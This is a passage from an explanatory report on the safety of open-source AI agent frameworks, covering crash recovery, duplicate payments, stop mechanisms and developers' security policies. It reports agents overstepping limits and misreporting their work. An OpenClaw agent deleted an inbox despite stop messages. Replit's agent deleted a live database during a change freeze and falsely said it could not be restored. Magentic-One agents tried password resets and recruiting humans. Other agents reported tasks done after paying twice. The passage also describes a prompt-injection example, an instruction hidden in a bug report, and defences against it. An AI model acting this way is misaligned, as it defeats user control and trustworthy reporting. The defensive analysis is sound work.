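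Many of the 295 advisories concern other software, such as programs for running models, so the total is not a count of flaws in agent frameworks. Widely used projects also attract more security researchers, so a long list of advisories may partly reflect closer scrutiny.

Microsoft has found flaws of this kind in its own frameworks. In May, Microsoft (2026) described one in Semantic Kernel that could let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on the machine hosting the agent. Microsoft later reported a flaw in AutoGen Studio, a visual tool for prototyping with AutoGen. A malicious web page could use a browsing agent to reach a service on the same computer and start programs there. The service trusted connections from its own machine, which is a poor safeguard when an agent on that machine opens web pages.

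AutoGen's maintainers responded by requiring authentication for the service and no longer accepting the start-up command from the connection. According to Microsoft, the flawed code never appeared in a packaged release, so it affected only people who built the software from the development version. The fix is mildly reassuring for companies that still run AutoGen, but Microsoft's own researchers reported the flaw, and an outsider might get a slower response.

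When Shifat and colleagues collected the advisories, about 80% of the flaws had a fix. Some fixes may be incomplete. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) points out that a patch can block the reported attack while the same weakness remains reachable through another part of the code. Users also have to install the fixes. A company that stays on one tested version avoids dependency drift but misses security patches, so it needs tests it can rerun quickly whenever an important update appears.

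## Tests and incidents: stopping, resuming and undoing a run

Even a well-maintained refund agent will sometimes crash or lose its connection partway through a run, and sometimes a person will want to stop it. What happens next depends on how much of the run the framework has saved and what the agent has already changed in the outside world.

### How a framework saves and resumes a run

LangGraph divides a run into nodes, which are pieces of code such as a call to the model or to a tool. It can save a checkpoint after each step. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three settings for when to save. The fastest saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash midway loses all progress since the last save. The second saves each step while the next one runs, which leaves a small risk of losing a checkpoint. The third waits for each save to finish before starting the next step.

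Approvals use the same mechanism. The developer's code calls the "interrupt" function, and LangGraph saves the state and waits for a person to reply. When the person replies, LangGraph restarts the whole node from its beginning, not from the line where it paused. If a node pays a refund and then asks a clerk to approve the email to the customer, it will pay the refund again after the clerk replies. LangChain therefore advises developers to place side effects after the interrupt or in a separate node. After a long pause, the code should also check that prices and policies have not changed.

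A person can also return a run to an older checkpoint and continue from there, which LangChain calls replay. Steps before the checkpoint keep their saved results, while later steps run again, including calls to the model and outside services. LangChain warns that these calls may return different results.

Engineers of distributed systems, in which a program depends on several machines, faced this problem long before language models. One of their remedies is durable execution, which records each completed step so that a restarted program need not repeat it. In Temporal, a durable execution platform, developers separate the workflow, the code that decides what to do next, from activities, which do outside work such as making payments. After a crash, Temporal reruns the workflow code but supplies the recorded result of every activity that had finished. This works only if the code makes the same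 decisions when given the same history. A language model may make different ones, so calls to it must also be activities. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* lets developers run LangGraph nodes as activities, and LangGraph has its own equivalent, called tasks.

Abnormal, an email security company, has described why it moved its agents to Temporal, including one that investigates suspicious emails. Each run of that agent used to be a single job in Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. If a run failed near the end, the next attempt started over and repeated every model call. This was acceptable while runs were short, but it became expensive as the agent made more calls. Each team also had to write its own recovery code. Temporal can retry a failed call without restarting the run. The account gives more detail on the design than on the gain in reliability. The agent also mostly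 reads and analyses, so repeating a step wastes money but does little harm.

### How a resumed agent pays twice

Durable execution does not by itself ensure that a payment happens exactly once. Suppose the refund agent runs on LangGraph with the safest setting, and the shop's payment tool doesn't check for earlier refunds:

1. The model requests a refund of $80, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint.
2. The payment tool sends the request, and the payment service transfers $80.
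3. The shop's server crashes before LangGraph saves the result.
4. The server restarts, and LangGraph loads the last checkpoint, which contains the request but no result.
5. LangGraph runs the payment node again, and the customer receives another $80.

The payment happens in one system and the checkpoint in another, so a crash can always occur between the two, even with more frequent checkpoints.

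The shop could tell the software never to repeat an interrupted payment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers this choice in its durable-execution software. The default, "at least once", reruns an interrupted step. "At most once" is meant for operations such as charging a card, and developers can combine it with a rule against retries. With both, the customer cannot receive the money twice, but a crash just before the payment would leave them with nothing until somebody noticed.

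The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. If a service receives a second request with the same key, it returns the result of the first and does nothing more. The resumed agent can safely resend the refund request, as long as the payment service supports these keys and the agent reuses the original one.

### When the model rewrites the request

Ordinary software usually repeats a request by running the same code on the same data. In the example above, LangGraph could do that too, because the checkpoint already contained the model's request. But if the last checkpoint was saved before the model's third pass, the model has to write the request again. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, it may write the reason as "damaged in transit" instead of "arrived cracked".

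Rewording a request can change its key. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a block of time. If the contents include the reason for a refund, a retry with a reworded reason gets a different key, and the payment service treats it as a new refund. A retry in the next block of time has the same effect.

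The model may also write the identifying number itself. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent access to a simulated bank that rejected transfers with a repeated reference number. When they restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, it made up a new number and the bank paid again. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test used only one model, Qwen3-32B, and one harness, Claude Code. But Zheng and colleagues also found user reports of repeated or stale side effects in 12 agent frameworks and tools, including LangGraph tools that ran again when a run resumed and CrewAI agents that sent emails twice.

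Two separate payments can also end up with the same key. If code computes the key only from the task and the request details, a customer owed two $80 refunds for two cracked kettles may receive only one. In a safer design, ordinary code creates a key for each intended payment, saves it in a checkpoint before the first attempt, and attaches it to every retry regardless of what the model writes.

### Tests with lost confirmations

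The same uncertainty can arise without a crash. A payment may go through but its confirmation may get lost, so the agent receives only a timeout. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription or migrating a database. It ran each task twice under otherwise identical conditions, once normally and once with the fault, which made it possible to distinguish agents that could not do the task from those that could do it but failed to recover.

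The main experiment used two small Llama models and 2,880 pairs of runs. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run in a pair succeeded, the run with the missing confirmation also succeeded 46.7% of the time. When the software simply retried after an error, 53% of the runs with a fault repeated an action that had already taken effect.

Newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded in about 79% of normal runs, but with simple retries they recovered in only 21% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Idempotency keys raised the recovery rate to 33%, because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that supported them. When the researchers added support for keys to all 12, the recovery rate rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

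The timing of the fault mattered as much as the method. The researchers compared three timings on four of the workflows, using the two newer models.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

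Retrying is harmless if the run stopped before changing anything. The hardest case is a run that stopped partway through a change, because the agent has to repair the half-finished work. Checking the current state before retrying worked in one of four workflows, where the agent could see which part was complete. In one of the other three, an interrupted Git command had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt.

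UndoBench also compared LangGraph with a plain loop that called the tools directly. Recovery rates were almost identical, at 46.5% for LangGraph and 47.0% for the plain loop, which suggests that LangGraph's loop makes little difference after a lost confirmation. However, Sah and colleagues left out LangGraph's checkpoints, which save its state, because the plain loop had no equivalent. They also did not test a crash between the confirmation and the checkpoint, which is what happened to the refund.

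All these percentages apply to runs in which the researchers caused a fault, so a company also needs to know how often faults occur. If one refund in 1,000 lost its confirmation, a shop with 10,000 refunds a day would have ten such cases. In the five UndoBench workflows with no protection against repetition, simple retries duplicated the action every time.

### Requests that arrive late or twice

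In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested more kinds of fault on nine models in 25,930 runs. The agents used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The test software recorded everything the services did, so it could count a duplicate action even if the agent later reversed it.

When the confirmation of an action was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had gone through. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. The result is far better than in UndoBench, probably because the model could decide what to do after the timeout. When Li added software that retried calls automatically before any error reached the model, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Developers should therefore check whether their framework, or a library it depends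 on, retries failed calls without reporting the failure to the model.

Li also instructed the models to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for the faults that a check could resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

Checking before retrying does not prevent a duplicate if the first request is still on its way. The agent looks for the payment, finds none and pays again, and then the first request arrives. The six strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of these runs. The network can also deliver a single request twice, which produces no error for the agent to notice. The same models had duplicates in 74% of those runs.

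Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem of late requests unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. When an agent finds no payment, it can't tell whether the request was lost or is just slow. If it always pays again after a lost request, it will also pay again whenever a request takes longer than the agent waits. In one test, requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to arrive. Waiting up to an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs but took 50 simulated minutes on average. When every service supported keys and software attached them, 94% of runs were right and the average time was 1.5 simulated minutes.

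Li measured the effect of keys by running four of the models, including one of the weaker ones, with two versions of the services. In the first, only billing and one social network accepted keys. In the second, every service accepted them wherever a repeated request could do harm.

| Fault | Duplicates with few keys | Duplicates with keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 9% | 4% |
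| Action done, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Request arrived late | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

When agents could attach a key, they did so in 98% of runs. In the tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from retries where the first attempt had no key, and from two cases where the model changed the key. Code that sets a fixed key in advance would prevent both mistakes.

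The choice of harness mattered little here too. Three production coding harnesses produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% for a minimal loop. To avoid double payments, a shop should therefore first check whether its payment service accepts keys or refuses to refund the same charge twice, since switching frameworks would probably help much less.

The most worrying result for a fully automated workflow is that the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. The shop would have to find the second payment by comparing its accounts with its orders.

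Agents were more careful when they had no way to check. The strongest models then asked a simulated human operator in 87% of runs, and the duplicate rate was 13%. The duplicate rate was 28% when they could check an up-to-date record, because they relied on it before it included the late request. A safeguard can also make agents less careful. When Li added software described as checking before any retry, one model, GPT-6 Sol, asked for help less often, and its duplicate rate after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

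### Rewinding the files as well as the conversation

Undoing a run is easier when the agent changes only files that the harness controls. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that saves the conversation and the working folder together each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint. The software then restores both and adds the agent's note on what it learned from the failed attempt.

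The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a list of hidden requirements. After every submission, the agent was told the first requirement it had failed. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of the tasks when it could only carry on from where it was, and 87.8% when it could rewind. With rewinding, success rates also rose by 23 and 16 percentage points in two other harnesses. The researchers also continued 50 failed runs both ways. Rewinding rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for carrying on.

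In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library without altering six deliberately damaged test files. It made the repairs, then overwrote the files by running a program with the wrong setting. An agent that carried on from there could not recreate them exactly. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. An agent that could rewind returned to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

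Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the software rewound the conversation but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when the agent carried on without a restore. The agent presumably worked from a conversation that no longer matched its files. A framework checkpoint that restores only the agent's own state creates the same mismatch. Without the note about the failed attempt, the success rate was 51.2%. This fits the earlier judgement by Wang and colleagues that a plain restore would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs.

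The tasks probably favoured rewinding, because the researchers built them around steps that affect one another and are often hard to reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agents also had an outside check that alerted them to errors, which a refund agent usually lacks.

AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it could not recover the $80. The shop needs to offset such effects with a second action, such as asking the customer to return the money. Some effects, like an email the customer has already read, are hard to offset well.

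### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act without approval. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to posts by Yue that Willison (2026) reproduced, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's input limit. Yue wrote that OpenClaw lost the instruction in the process.

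The agent then began to clear the inbox. According to Willison's description of Yue's screenshot, Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. Yue killed all the processes there, according to the exchange in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

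Compaction is Yue's explanation, and it may be incomplete. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue mentions having earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions in the agent's files, and wonders whether one remained. When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it answered that it did and had violated it. This answer is weak evidence that the instruction wasn't lost, because Yue's question had just restated the rule and a model's explanation of its own past behaviour is unreliable.

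The agent also wrote the rule into a memory file and promised that it would not happen again. A rule in a file is harder to lose than one in a conversation, but the model still has to follow it. Enforcing the rule in code offers firmer protection. If the program had required Yue's approval before every deletion, which LangGraph's interrupt can do, the agent could not have deleted emails without it, even after losing the instruction. Giving the agent permission to read emails but not delete them would also have prevented the deletions.

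A similar incident in July 2025 involved Replit, a company that sells a proprietary coding agent as an online service. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the app's live database. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones.

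Both users relied on a written instruction to restrain an agent that had the power to delete. The Replit case suggests that the problem is not limited to open-source frameworks, though it is not direct evidence about them. The main difference was that Replit ran the service and could fix it for every customer, whereas OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, so a fix protects only the people who install it.

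### A stop the model reads and a stop outside it

Yue's messages did not stop the run. It is unclear whether the model read them and carried on, or whether they were queued behind work already under way. Either way, a stop request that the model has to read and follow can fail for the same reasons as any other instruction.

OpenClaw may have had a better mechanism. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* quotes a reply on X claiming that the single word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort its current task. Yue had sent only longer variations. If the reply is right, the program would have acted directly on the word "stop" alone, but it passed Yue's longer messages to the model as ordinary text. That would be a real stop mechanism, but a poor one for someone in a panic, because it depends on exact wording.

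Since version 1.2, LangGraph has let another program request that a run stop, independently of the model. LangGraph then ends the run after the current step and saves a checkpoint. The stop can be delayed because a node that is already running continues to its end, and one that is retrying a failed call continues until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. If a single node contained a loop that deleted emails one by one, the request would take effect only after the loop had finished. LangChain recommends adding a time limit and forced cancellation where developers need a firm upper bound on the delay.

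Killing the process is faster, but it can leave a step half done. If someone kills the refund agent during a payment, the request may already have been sent, which puts the shop back at step 3 of the earlier example. A person or a program should check what the payment service did before the run resumes. A third option is to block the agent's access to the service, for instance by cancelling the payment tool's password. This works even if another copy of the agent is still running, but it cannot undo a payment the service has already made.

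A company would want both an orderly stop and a forced one, and should test both while the agent is busy. UndoBench, AgentRewind and Li's experiments tested recovery, but none measured how quickly a person can halt a running agent.

### What incident records can show

Public databases collect incidents like Yue's, which is number 1542 in the AI Incident Database (2026). The entry was created on 18 June, almost four months after the event, and links to one news report, although many outlets covered the story.

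The summaries in such records can obscure the cause of an incident. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is an entry in an OECD monitor that gathers cases automatically from the news. According to its AI-generated summary, the agent ignored Yue's commands, and according to its explanation, the agent also ignored a safety rule. In Yue's own account, the rule had dropped out of the conversation. The repair depends on which version is right, since a model that ignores a rule needs better training or a hard limit, while a lost rule could be kept outside the part of the conversation that the software shortens.

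A well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen, and it often shows which control was missing. It cannot show how often the failure happens, because nobody records how many inboxes OpenClaw has tidied without trouble. The Yue and Lemkin cases therefore cannot show whether OpenClaw or Replit's agent is safer.

News coverage also depends on who was affected. A safety director at Meta losing hundreds of emails is newsworthy, while a small shop with the same problem may never report it. Incidents are also easier to connect with a finished product such as OpenClaw than with a framework inside another company's system. A customer given a wrong refund by an agent built on LangGraph would complain about the shop and probably never learn that LangGraph was involved.

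## What framework developers say about safety and control

Developers of agent frameworks publish security policies, safety guides and warnings. These documents are good evidence of what a framework does by default and what its users have to add, but not of how often agents fail, because they contain hardly any failure rates. A detailed warning about particular behaviour probably reflects something the developers saw. Developers may write some warnings mainly to avoid blame, but they have less reason to because open-source licences usually disclaim liability already.

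The developers concede that some of the software is unfinished, that users have to contain the agent themselves, and that some problems have no adequate solution yet. A company can avoid unfinished software by choosing another product, and it can pay its own engineers to contain an agent, but it can't buy a solution to the remaining problems until someone finds one.

### Early warnings

AutoGPT, which appeared in 2023, was one of the first widely used open-source agents. It normally asked the user to authorise its actions, but a setting called continuous mode removed this step. Its developers marked the setting with a skull and a warning sign and described it as "NOT recommended", because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Users could limit how long it ran and stop it by pressing Ctrl+C. AutoGPT also confined the agent's files to one folder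 unless the user lifted the restriction. Several later frameworks, by contrast, run tools without asking for authorisation by default.

Microsoft released Magentic-One, the team of agents behind many of the failed runs in Who&When, in November 2024. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues reported in their paper *Magentic-One* that, during development, a wrong setting caused the agents to repeatedly fail to log in to a benchmark's website, which led to the account being temporarily suspended. The agents then tried to reset the password. In other cases, they tried to recruit people for help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and drafting a freedom of information request to a government body. None of these attempts succeeded, because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts or because a human observer stopped them.

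This report is more informative than a general warning, but it omits the number of runs and covers models that are now old. It also shows a gap in Microsoft's testing. The team had tested for harmful content, prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), and found no added risk from the design. But the agents that tried to email textbook authors had got stuck on an ordinary task and were looking for another way to finish it, with no attack involved. A refund agent with an email tool might, for example, respond to a rejected payment by asking the finance department to send the money.

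Microsoft's documentation for Magentic-One tells users to run the agents in containers (isolated software environments), monitor the logs and keep a person involved. It also recommends limiting the agents' internet access and keeping sensitive data away from them. Even with these precautions, agents may occasionally try "recruiting humans for help" or accept a website's cookie agreement on their own.

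### Unfinished software

AutoGen Studio, the prototyping tool in which Microsoft later found a security flaw, is the clearest example of unfinished software. Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio* describes it as "a research prototype" that is "not meant to be a production-ready app". It has not been rigorously tested against jailbreaking, and it does not ensure that the model can reach only the data its user may see. Microsoft tells developers to build production applications on AutoGen itself and add the security features, but this advice is outdated because AutoGen is now in maintenance mode.

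OpenClaw's developers describe their software more vaguely, as "both a product and an experiment". Even so, businesses already rely on the code, as Microsoft does for Scout.

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have both passed version 1.0, so a company can't blame their limitations on early development. The version number means that the developers promise stable interfaces and maintenance, but the promise does not cover the behaviour of agents built with the frameworks.

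### Containment left to the user

Microsoft calls security "a shared responsibility" between Agent Framework and the developers who use it, but leaves much of it to the developers. By default, the framework runs every tool without asking the user, and it sets no limits on the length of inputs and outputs or on the rate of requests. Microsoft tells developers to trust the values a model passes to a tool no more than text a stranger typed into a website, so a payment tool should verify the order number and the amount.

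Microsoft also generally recommends human approval for tools that change data, make purchases or send messages, especially if nobody can reverse the action. A refund tool fits this description. However, if a clerk needs 30 seconds to check a refund, checking 10,000 refunds a day takes about 83 hours of work. A shop that wants full automation therefore has to depart from this advice and rely on the checks inside the payment tool.

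LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that a model may use its access in any way its permissions allow. If a database password allows deletion, the model may delete data, whatever its instructions are. Good design can "reduce, but not eliminate" the chance of a mistake, so LangChain recommends combining several layers of protection. For example, developers can use a read-only password together with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. This is ordinary security practice, but following it would have prevented the inbox deletion.

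Containment matters even more in smolagents, a framework from the AI company Hugging Face, because its main type of agent acts by writing Python code. According to *Secure code execution*, this code runs by default in the developer's own environment. Hugging Face wrote an interpreter that loads only the software packages the user has listed and limits the number of operations. The team had never seen it allow damage, but still described it as "not watertight". For example, a model with permission to process images could save thousands of them and fill the hard drive.

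The clean record is encouraging, but no one can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from it without knowing how many runs it covers. When Hugging Face announced further checks, it still warned that running code locally is "NEVER 100% safe" and recommended a sandbox for production. A sandbox protects the company's computers from the agent's code, but it would not stop a refund agent from paying the wrong sum, because the payment tool has to connect to systems outside the sandbox.

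### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's developers have published the most explicit account of whom and what their software trusts. Their *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway, the program that receives messages, applies the user's settings and controls the agents, serves one person or one team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent can use its tools. If a shop let customers write to an OpenClaw agent that could pay refunds, any customer could try to steer the payment tool. OpenClaw does not support sharing an agent among people who may be hostile, and recommends separate gateways for them, which is hardly practical for a shop with thousands of customers.

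By default, the OpenClaw agent runs commands on its user's machine without asking for approval. Its developers call this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". Users can turn approvals on, but the developers describe these as "guardrails for operator intent", not a way to isolate hostile users. An approval applies to one exact command and, where possible, one script file. If the script then loads other files, OpenClaw can't always check what they contain. Users need sandboxes and separate machines for a strong boundary, and sandboxing is off by default.

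OpenClaw recommends deciding first who may talk to the agent and then where it may act. The model comes last, and users should "assume the model can be manipulated". The maintainers applied this principle in a security advisory of 5 May, which describes the model as "not a trusted principal" (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026). After the fix, an agent can change only a few of its own settings.

These priorities work better against attackers than against honest mistakes. In the deleted-inbox incident, the instructions came from the agent's rightful user, so no identity check could have helped, though limits on where and how the agent could act might have helped. The first step in OpenClaw's guide for a misbehaving agent is to quit the app or kill the gateway process, which is roughly what Yue did.

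The trust model also determines what counts as a vulnerability. OpenClaw usually closes a report without action if the attacker manipulated the model but did not get past a login, a policy or a sandbox. Its advisories therefore omit a kind of failure that many companies would care about, so a short list of advisories would be weak evidence that an OpenClaw agent is safe to deploy.

At least one default has become less restrictive. According to an older copy of its guide, OpenClaw by default limited an agent to its current session and any sessions it had started. Now any agent outside a sandbox can by default read and message every agent's sessions on the same gateway, including other users' conversations. This is consistent with one trusted team per gateway, but if a company put its sales and payroll agents on the same gateway, a sales agent outside a sandbox could read payroll conversations.

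### Problems without an adequate solution

Two Microsoft research projects present human oversight as an unsolved problem. Fourney and colleagues wrote that reducing the risks of agents "will require new ideas and extensive research". They suggested that agents should learn to judge whether an action can be undone, and pause for human input before deleting a file, sending an email or filing a form.

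Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* (2025) presents an open-source prototype, built on AutoGen and Magentic-One, for studying "open questions" about human oversight. The paper's case for involving a person is that users of fully autonomous agents may not know what an agent can do, what it is doing or whether they can still intervene. They may also have expectations about the task that they never wrote down.

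Users can edit Magentic-UI's plan before it runs, then watch each action and take over the browser at any time. Magentic-UI also asks for permission before actions it classifies as irreversible, such as clicking a button that has side effects. By default, this protection depends on the software recognising such actions, but users can choose to require approval for every action.

Magentic-UI answered GAIA questions more accurately when a simulated user helped it. The simulated users were language models, one stronger than the agents it was helping and another with extra information about the task. The experiment is evidence that good advice helps an agent, but it did not test whether a real person would notice a harmful action after approving a hundred harmless ones.

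Prompt injection is the other problem that developers describe as open. OpenClaw's developers say it "is not solved", even with strong instructions to the model. Restricting who may write to the agent isn't enough, because an attacker can also put instructions in a web page or an attached document. OpenClaw therefore relies on restrictions outside the model, and its developers suggest having a separate agent without dangerous tools read untrusted text and pass on a summary.

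The table sorts the developers' statements by what they concede. A dash means that the document makes no clear statement of that kind.

| Source and software | Software is unfinished | User must supply containment | No adequate method yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT, continuous mode | – | "Use at your own risk" | – |
| Fourney and colleagues, Magentic-One | – | Sandboxes and human monitoring | Risks need "new ideas and extensive research" |
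| Microsoft Research, Magentic-UI | "research prototype" | – | "open questions" on oversight |
| Microsoft, AutoGen Studio | "not meant to be a production-ready app" | Developers must add security features | – |
| OpenClaw | "both a product and an experiment" | Sandboxing is optional | Prompt injection "is not solved" |
| LangChain | – | "Limit permissions" | – |
| Hugging Face, smolagents | – | Remote sandbox for "maximum security" | – |
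| Microsoft, Agent Framework | – | "a shared responsibility" | – |

LangChain's policy also contains the sentence "No security technique is perfect", but this is true of all software, not just agents. The developers' most common concession is that users must supply containment. It is also the easiest to verify, since anyone can read the code and see whether a tool runs without approval.

The statements about oversight need more caution. They come from research announcements of 2024 and 2025, and researchers have a professional reason to stress how much remains to be discovered. Companies that sell a remedy also benefit commercially from stressing the difficulty. Tanke, Roy and Bhadauria wrote in *Best practices for building agentic AI applications with Foundry Agent Service* (November 2026) that building an agent has become easy, but making an agentic application reliable and secure "is still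 hard". They may well be right, but their article promotes a service that Microsoft sells to developers with this problem.

### Why the defaults are open

OpenClaw and Microsoft both present their open defaults as deliberate choices. OpenClaw assumes that the user owns the machine and trusts the agent's instructions because they are the user's own. Microsoft leaves resource limits to developers because the right limits depend on the application. The same reasoning applies to approvals, since a tool that looks up orders needs different rules from one that pays out money, and Agent Framework can't distinguish them until the developer does. If it required approval for every tool call, it would interrupt the kettle refund three times, twice for harmless lookups.

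The argument is weaker when a developer has not thought about a tool. A framework could require approval by default and let developers exempt harmless tools, much as AutoGPT required it unless the user switched to continuous mode. Forgetting a setting would then cause a delay instead of an unwanted payment. This would mean some extra work for everyone whose agent only reads data.

OpenClaw takes this stricter approach to access. Unknown senders must wait for the user's approval, and the agent's browser cannot open private network addresses unless the user allows it. The defaults strictly limit who can reach the agent but place few limits on what it may do for them. This is defensible for a personal assistant but suits a refund desk badly, because strangers must be able to write to the desk and the main danger is what the agent then does.

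### What developers have added

The frameworks now include many of the controls recommended in the early warnings, such as pauses for approval. LangGraph adds checkpoints. OpenClaw includes a command that checks an installation for risky settings, as well as a strict configuration that users can copy.

Microsoft has also added a feature called FIDES to Agent Framework. Microsoft argues that the usual defences against prompt injection, such as telling the model to ignore instructions in an email, "fail silently" when an attacker finds the right wording. FIDES instead labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or tied to a user's identity. When a run combines several pieces, the most restrictive labels apply to the combined content. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares these labels with what the tool accepts.

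Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on a public website. An attacker hides an instruction in a report telling the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. FIDES labels the report as untrusted. If the model follows the instruction and reads the file, FIDES also labels the run as private. The comment tool accepts only public content, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to decide. The developer can also hide the report from the main model and have a second model, which has no tools, read and summarize it.

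FIDES is experimental, works only in Python and has to be switched on. It is also awkward for refunds, because it treats the customer's email and everything after it in the run as untrusted. If the payment tool refuses untrusted content, FIDES will stop every refund or send it to a clerk. Otherwise, the shop again depends on the tool's own checks. FIDES is therefore more useful where an agent reads outside text but rarely has to act on it.

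Agent Framework can record runs in a standard format, but Microsoft advises against recording the full text of messages and tool results in production, because they may contain personal data. A shop that follows this advice may later be unable to tell which version of its refund policy the model was given. It would need a separate record of the relevant facts that leaves out sensitive data.

In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent software, published *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production*. In it, Angie Jones, a vice president of the foundation, describes how such controls could fit together. Jones opens with an example in which a customer wants to change the address on account 123. The support ticket contains a typo, so the agent changes account 132, and the customer database reports success. Jones argues that better prompts and stronger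 models can improve an agent's responses but "can't provide guarantees for actions". She says the model should only propose an action, and a separate policy service, written in ordinary code, should decide whether to allow it.

In this design, the agent receives permission for one specific change, such as a new address on account 123, and the permission expires after use. The system also records where each piece of stored information came from. Warning the model about untrusted information is not enough without other checks. In one test that Jones cites, a warning reduced one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

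Jones also recommends having code pass a case to a person when the agent's confidence is low. But this check can only be as reliable as the confidence score, which for one recent model in the Princeton experiments was barely better than chance on GAIA.

In the address example, the policy service can compare the agent's request with the change the customer approved. When a fully automated workflow handles a refund, nobody has approved a sum in advance, so the service can only check the request against the order database and the shop's rules. It can reject an $800 refund for an $80 kettle, or a second refund for the same order, but it can't verify that the kettle was cracked.

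## Surveys, interviews and usage data from those who deploy agents

Framework developers advise companies to restrict what an agent can access and to have people approve risky actions. Surveys, interviews and usage records give some idea of what companies do in practice, but they rarely include failure rates, and most come from people whose agents worked well enough to keep.

### The production study

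*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents and a survey of people who build them, conducted between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the teams had an agent in full production and six had one in a late pilot, in fields such as insurance, human resources and software maintenance. The survey received 306 valid responses, but the main results use only the 86 about systems in production or pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

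| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most 10 steps before it needs user input | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Agent takes at most 4 steps before it needs user input | 47% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Agent follows a structured workflow | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Team built the agent without an outside framework | 85% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Team uses an outside framework | 61% | 29 surveyed systems |
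| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |
| Team has no benchmark for its agent | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| "Core technical performance" ranked first | 38% | 29 surveyed systems |

In one fixed workflow, an AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each task but cannot change the overall plan. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

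Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main challenge in developing agents, but their survey supports this only weakly. The 38% figure represents 11 of 29 people, and the category they ranked also includes scalability, speed and computing resources. They were also asked what was most important, not what was hardest. The interviews are better evidence, because teams described relying on experts when their test sets were incomplete, seeing more errors as tasks grew more complex, and struggling to connect agents to older systems.

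The 68% figure for steps shows that most runs are short, which gives errors less chance to add up, but it does not show that an employee reviews what the agent does. The survey asked how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from its user, and the user could be a customer or another program. The fully automated kettle refund, for example, takes four passes and then waits for the customer's next message, so its developer could truthfully answer "four or fewer" even though no clerk saw the payment.

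An agent run with few steps can still do harm. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) distinguishes a workflow that saves a model's email as a draft from one that sends it. Both might take the same number of steps, but only the first lets someone correct the email before it goes out.

### Why teams build their own

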